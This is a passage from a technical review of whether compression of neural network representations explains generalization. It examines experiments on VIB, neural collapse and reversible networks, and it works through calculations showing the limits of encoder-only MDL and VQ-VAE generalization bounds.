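VIB, for example, adds noise to the representation, limits its size and makes overconfident predictions harder. It also changes the gradients and therefore the solution that training reaches. Noise alone probably does not explain the gains, because in experiments by Dubois and colleagues, noise without a penalty reduced the test loss far less than VIB did. The penalty's other effects could still explain them, and the same problem applies to the accuracy gains from learned priors.

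Results with weight decay are just as hard to interpret. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, found that weight decay made their ReLU networks compress and also stopped them from overfitting. They suggest that compression may have prevented the overfitting, but smaller weights could have caused both effects.

In a further experiment with 216 small networks, Kawaguchi and colleagues found that adding a bottleneck penalty to training made I(X;U) and I(X;U|Y) worse predictors of the generalization gap. One likely reason is that training then optimizes the measure directly and can lower it in ways that don't improve performance on new data, with the memorizing encoder as the extreme case.

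The dropout experiments of Adilova and colleagues are a better test of clustering because the noise level stayed the same. The strength of the clustering term clearly affected the clustering ratio (rank correlation 0.96) but had no consistent effect on the generalization gap (rank correlation about 0.05).

Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, reached a similar conclusion about neural collapse, an extreme form of geometric compression in which all training examples of a class end up at nearly the same point. Networks trained with terms that encouraged collapse generalized as well as networks trained with terms that prevented it.

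They also studied grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training set and does well on new data only much later. A small transformer learned modular arithmetic from half of the possible examples. Its training representations began to cluster while it was still memorizing, before test accuracy rose, which would also happen in an encoder that only memorizes.

Han and colleagues found a stronger link with flatness, which is how little the loss rises when the weights change slightly. Training that discouraged flat solutions delayed generalization, even in networks that normally generalize without delay. This intervention has the same weakness as the others, because the term that discourages flatness may also make training harder in other ways.

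### Networks that keep all their input

One good classifier that does not compress is enough to refute the claim that compression is necessary. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built a deep image classifier in which every layer before the final classification stage can be reversed exactly. Each block divides its input into two halves, a and b, and computes

a′ = b and b′ = a + F(b),

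where F is an ordinary stack of convolutional layers. To reverse the block, set b = a′ and a = b′ − F(a′). F itself need not be reversible. With F(b) = b², for example, the inputs a = 3 and b = 2 become 2 and 7. The first output gives back b = 2, and subtracting 2² from the second gives back a = 3, even though squaring a number destroys its sign. Ordinary networks also discard information when they reduce an image's resolution. The i-RevNet instead moves neighbouring pixels into separate channels, which keeps every value.

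| Network | ImageNet error | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, only partly reversible | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, wider layers | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, constant layer size | 26.7% | 29 million |

The wider version matched the ordinary network but had seven times as many parameters. The version of similar size had an error rate 2 percentage points higher, a gap that Jacobsen and colleagues think further tuning could reduce. Reconstructing ImageNet images from the last reversible layer of the smaller version gave a relative error of about three parts in a million, so the network kept nearly all the information in practice as well as in theory.

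These results refute the view that hidden layers must discard information about the input, but they leave open whether the final stage must do so. After the last reversible layer, the i-RevNet averages each channel over the image and converts the averages into class scores, reducing about 150,000 numbers to 1,000. Defenders of the bottleneck can reply that the compression happens there.

Chelombiev and colleagues offer some support for this reply. They trained the small 2017 network from 50 random starting points for each activation function and compared compression with accuracy. Generalization correlated positively with compression in the final softmax layer but had no significant correlation with compression in the hidden layers.

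The reply is correct but makes the claim much weaker. Any classifier that picks one of 1,000 labels reduces an image to at most 10 bits, whether the label is right or wrong. A confident network's outputs also cluster near a few points, so a correlation between output compression and accuracy may only show that better-trained networks are more confident. And if the encoder includes the final layer, it has already classified the image, so the decoder has almost nothing left to do.

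Jacobsen and colleagues favour a more interesting alternative, geometric compression. In the i-RevNet, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier both became more accurate with depth. In a test with 100 classes, about 200 directions of the final representation preserved nearly all of the accuracy. The network had arranged the classes so that a simple decoder could separate them, while keeping details that the decoder could ignore. This is compatible with the neural collapse experiments, because a class can spread widely in directions the decoder does not use.

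### The measure with the best evidence

Prequential regret has the strongest correlations with generalization, measured on residual networks that nearly fit their CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training data. It predicts generalization well but does little to explain it, because it consists largely of test losses on images held back during training. It also describes the whole network rather than the encoder's representation.

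Among measures of the representation, I(X;U|Y) has the best support on the CIFAR-10 residual networks, especially when combined with a measure of what the encoder learned from the training set. The combined measure had Kendall correlations of 0.57 to 0.66 with the generalization gap. The decoder-relative measure of Dubois and colleagues had correlations of about 0.5, but the two studies used different networks, so these figures can't be used to rank the measures.

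The evidence for I(X;U) alone is weaker, because its relation to accuracy changes sign between architectures and reversible networks perform well without reducing it in their hidden layers. Geiger had already judged the evidence against a causal link between information-plane compression and generalization more convincing than the evidence for one, and the later experiments support that judgment. None of these correlations extends to large language models. The ratio that Conklin and colleagues measured in those models correlates with benchmark scores, which do not measure the generalization gap.

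## How far generalization can be assigned to the encoder alone

Prequential regret measures the encoder and decoder together. Sefidgaran and colleagues instead assign generalization to the encoder, and their main support is a bound whose leading term does not involve the decoder. However, some decoders can generalize better than others from the same representation even when the bound holds for all of them. In the worst-case test by Dubois and colleagues, two decoders using the same frozen encoder both fitted the training images but had very different test losses.

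### A test with 2,000 examples

A small calculation, which does not come from the papers, shows how much the encoder determines and how much of that the bound detects. Take 1,000 training examples and 1,000 ghost examples, with 500 of each of two labels in both sets. The encoder is deterministic and outputs 0 or 1. It outputs the correct label for every training example but the wrong one for 10% of the ghost examples of each label. The gap between the two error rates then depends on the decoder:

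| Decoder | Training error | Ghost error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies U | 0% | 10% | 10 |
| Always answers 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Reverses U | 100% | 90% | −10 |

The encoder limits the generalization gap to between −10 and 10 points, and the decoder determines where in that range it falls. The bound is the same for all three decoders, including the one that ignores U and so has no gap.

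To calculate the bound, count the ways to rearrange the representations among examples with the same label. Each label has 1,000 examples across the two sets, and 50 of them have the wrong representation. There are C(1000, 50) possible arrangements, and the logarithm of that number is 195.7 nats. Both labels together give a description length MDL(Q) of about 391 nats. The 2023 bound for two classes is then

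2√((2 × 391 + 4) / 1000) = 1.77.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing.

Suppose the encoder is wrong on 10% of the examples in both sets. With the copying decoder, both error rates are 10%. No decoder can produce a gap between them, because each combination of label and representation is equally common in the two sets. But each label now has 100 wrong representations among its 1,000 examples, so the description length rises to 644 nats and the bound to 2.27.

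| | Errors on ghost examples only | Errors on both sets |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap any decoder can produce | 0.10 | 0 |
| MDL(Q) | 391 nats | 644 nats |
| 2023 bound | 1.77 | 2.27 |

The bound is therefore higher for the encoder that generalizes perfectly. Both values are valid upper limits, so this does not contradict the theorem, but it makes the description length a poor guide for choosing between these two encoders.

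This is because most of the description length has nothing to do with overfitting. In the first case, randomly shuffling the representations within each label would put all the errors in the ghost set with a probability of about e^(−72), so only 72 of the 391 nats reflect the uneven split between the sets. The other 319 specify which ghost examples the encoder gets wrong. In the second case, only about 5 of the 644 nats reflect how the errors divide between the sets, and the rest specify which examples the encoder gets wrong.

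The sharper theorem that Sefidgaran and colleagues proved in 2025 improves the first figure, but its upper bounds are still far above the actual ghost error, which is 10% in both cases. In the first case, the bound is about 47% without the theorem's residual for unequal label counts and about 51% with a typical residual, which is no better than guessing. In the second case, the bound is 86%.

These bounds work best when examples with the same label have almost interchangeable representations. With 1,000 training examples and two classes, the 2023 bound is 0.13 if the encoder makes no errors in either set. One wrong representation among the 2,000 adds 6.9 nats and raises the bound to 0.27. Larger samples lower the bound only if the description length grows more slowly than n, which it does not when the encoder has a constant error rate.

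### Where the decoder comes back

The lossy version of the theorem seems to offer a way out, because it measures the description length of a simplified encoder. The simplest choice is an encoder that gives every input the same representation. Its description length is zero, so the first term of the bound falls to

2√(4 / 1000) = 0.13.

The theorem then adds ε, the allowance for any extra generalization error in the real network. A decoder that copies a constant representation always gives the same answer, so the simplified network has no gap. In the case where the encoder errs only on ghost examples, ε must therefore be at least 0.10, which is the gap that the theorem was supposed to bound. The result is

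gap ≤ 0.13 + gap,

which is true of any network, including one that has memorized its training set.

In the case with errors on both sets, ε can be zero and the bound is 0.13. But choosing ε = 0 requires already knowing that the network has no gap. Setting ε from how often the two networks disagree avoids that requirement, but here they disagree on half of all examples, so ε must be 1 and the bound is 1.13.

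A less drastic simplification, such as replacing each representation with its cluster's center, can avoid this circularity only if the decoder's boundaries lie far from the clusters.

### The missing ghost half

The description length covers training and ghost representations together, but the penalties used in practice cover only the training representations. Sefidgaran and colleagues pointed this out for VIB in 2023, and in their 2025 paper they also use only the training representations for the mixture prior, because test data are not available during training.

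The omitted half would expose a memorizing encoder. Suppose that such an encoder places training examples labeled 1 at a mean of 1, and everything else at −1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If each label's prior matches the training representations, the penalty on the training set is zero. With the same prior, the penalty for every unseen example labeled 1 would be 200 nats, because its mean is 20 standard deviations from the center for its label. Training doesn't include the penalty on unseen examples, so the penalty it does include doesn't favor an encoder that has learned the real pattern.

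The moving average that Sefidgaran and colleagues use as a partial substitute for ghost data makes the prior less dependent on any one batch, as does the noise in the 2025 algorithm. But ghost data must be new to the encoder, and a moving average only makes the current batch fairly new to the prior. The encoder has already trained on those images in earlier passes. The prior also lags behind the encoder only briefly. With the published settings, each update moves a center 1% of the way to its target. One pass through CIFAR-10 takes 391 batches, enough to cover 98% of the distance to a stationary target, and training lasts 200 passes. A stable memorizing encoder would therefore have a well-matched prior for nearly all of training. Noise blurs the centers but provides no information about where the encoder would map unseen images.

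The bounds that Sefidgaran and colleagues prove for imperfectly symmetric priors do not fill this gap either, because they still contain the relative entropy for the training and ghost representations together. A mixture prior shared by all examples of a class already satisfies their definition of symmetry, even if it was fitted to the training representations, because swapping two representations with the same label leaves their joint probability unchanged. The harder problem is that nobody has measured how much the ghost representations contribute to the relative entropy.

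A researcher could measure the ghost half by setting aside some labeled images, running them through the trained encoder and calculating their penalty under the learned prior. If the penalty is much larger for held-out images than for training images, the encoder treats the two differently. The held-out images would stop being new if they influenced training, so the ghost half is practical as a diagnostic but not as part of the training loss. This measurement would also show whether the accuracy gains of the mixture prior come with a shorter description of unseen images.

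### Autoencoders with discrete codes

*Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for VQ-VAEs* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2025) applies this division of labor beyond classification, to vector-quantized variational autoencoders (VQ-VAEs), which learn to reconstruct their inputs without labels. In their model, the encoder maps an input to a point, replaces that point with one of the K learned vectors in a codebook, and passes that vector to the decoder. The original VQ-VAE always picks the nearest vector, while some later versions pick one at random, with nearer vectors more likely to be chosen.

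The bounds concern the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between an input and its reconstruction. This loss is at most Δ if no two inputs are more than √Δ apart. The generalization gap is the absolute difference between the expected loss on new data and the expected loss on training data.

The first of their encoder-only theorems states that

gap ≤ 2Δ√((A + B) / n) + Δ/√n.

A is the relative entropy between the codes of the training inputs and a prior chosen without reference to the data. B compares the codes of the training and ghost inputs with a prior that averages over random swaps between the two sets. Neither contains the decoder, although the encoder and decoder are trained together. An earlier analysis by Mbacke and colleagues required an untrained decoder.

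Futami and Fujisawa prove that A/n generally does not shrink as n grows, even with the best possible prior. With 128 codes, a uniform prior and an encoder that always picks the nearest vector, A/n is log 128, or 4.85 nats. The bound is then at least 4.4Δ, more than four times the largest possible loss.

They therefore prove a second theorem without A:

gap ≤ 3Δ√(D / n) + Δ/√n.

D compares the codes of all 2n inputs with a prior that averages over all reorderings of those inputs. The paper argues that D/n falls to zero if the encoder is suitably regularized and does not retain too much information about its training set.

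The definition of D does not seem to support this. For example, an encoder that was not trained on the data might assign half of the inputs to each of two codes. The codes can then be ordered in C(2n, n) ways, so D is about 1.39n nats and the bound stays near 3.5Δ for any n. The problem is the same as in the 2,000-example test, but it is worse without labels because the prior must allow any two inputs to exchange codes.

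A third theorem, for versions that choose codes at random, replaces D with the complexity of the family of encoders. For one fixed encoder, the complexity term vanishes and the bound can be reduced to Δ/√n. As stated, this bound cannot hold for every codebook size. Suppose that a million equally likely images each have their own code, and that the encoder almost always picks the right one. A decoder trained on 10,000 of the images could store those images and output a blank image for every other code. Its training loss would be close to zero, but about 99% of new images would come out blank. If a blank image is at a squared distance of Δ/4 from a typical image, the gap between the training loss and the expected loss on new images is about 0.25Δ, while the bound is only 0.01Δ.

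In this example, the encoder has learned nothing from the training set, and all the overfitting happens in the decoder. An encoder-only bound can cover such cases only if it grows with the number of distinctions the encoder passes on.

The experiments fit the weaker claim that decoder size often matters little. On MNIST, with 128 codes of 64 coordinates each, Futami and Fujisawa added residual blocks of about 74,000 parameters each to the decoder, and the gap barely changed. They report similar results for other datasets and decoder designs. This is expected in their model, because the decoder receives one of K codes and so can produce only K different reconstructions, however many parameters it has. But these experiments do not test the worst decoder that a given encoder would allow. A stronger test would freeze the encoder and search for decoders that fit the training data but reconstruct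 new images badly, as Dubois and colleagues did for classification.

Futami and Fujisawa note that the decoder still has to fit the training data, since the gap between training and test loss can be small even when both losses are high. But they also describe the generation of new data as entirely independent of the decoder. This conflicts with their own bound on the distance between the real and generated distributions, which includes twice the training reconstruction loss, a term that depends directly on the decoder.

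### Encoders trained on other data

Many systems now use a pretrained encoder. If it stays frozen, and neither its training nor its selection involved the new training set S, then I(W_e;S) is zero. The encoder cannot have memorized S, and it has not been fitted to the training examples any more than to new ones. In this case, Kawaguchi and colleagues' simpler theorem for an encoder fixed in advance applies.

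Freezing the encoder largely reverses the usual roles of the encoder and decoder. Only the decoder can then overfit S. The encoder limits how low the risk can go, because no decoder can recover label information that the representation has lost. In the 2,000-example test, if the encoder errs on 10% of both sets, every decoder has an error of at least 10%.

The generalization error is also much easier to bound. A two-valued representation allows only four deterministic decoders for two labels. By the Hoeffding argument from the four-value example, the population risk therefore exceeds the empirical risk by at most 4.7 percentage points, with 95% confidence and 1,000 training examples. The encoder-only bound for the same representation was 2.27. If a developer uses S to pick the best of 100 pretrained encoders, the encoder is no longer strictly independent of S, but the limit rises only to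 6.7 points, because the bound then has to cover 400 combinations of encoder and decoder.

The description length of a reused encoder also depends on the task. Suppose a frozen encoder correctly identifies handwritten digits and outputs one of ten values. If the task is to name the digit, all examples with the same label have the same representation, so the description length is zero. If the task is to tell even digits from odd ones, each label covers five representations, so the description length is about 3.2n nats and the bound is about 5.1 at any sample size. But the decoder only has to learn one answer for each of the ten values, and counting its 1,024 possible rules limits the generalization gap to 2.2 percentage points with 10,000 examples. Sefidgaran and colleagues leave bounds for several tasks at once to future work, although reuse across tasks is one of the main reasons to train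 an encoder separately.

A frozen encoder does not prevent overfitting if it passes on too much detail. If every input has its own representation, a flexible decoder can memorize the training labels and fail on all other inputs, even though I(W_e;S) is zero. The original argument for compression is strongest here, because memorized labels cannot enter the representation through encoder training. But an encoder penalty has no effect on a frozen network, so any further compression has to come from a new module, and any further regularization from the decoder.

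These advantages weaken as soon as the encoder trains on S. Sefidgaran and colleagues, for example, trained their pretrained ResNet18 further on the target dataset. Good starting weights may have made memorization less likely, but they do not make the final encoder independent of S. An encoder pretrained on a large collection of web images may also depend on S, because the collection may already include part of it. If pretraining also used the labels of those images, the encoder could have memorized them before the new task began.
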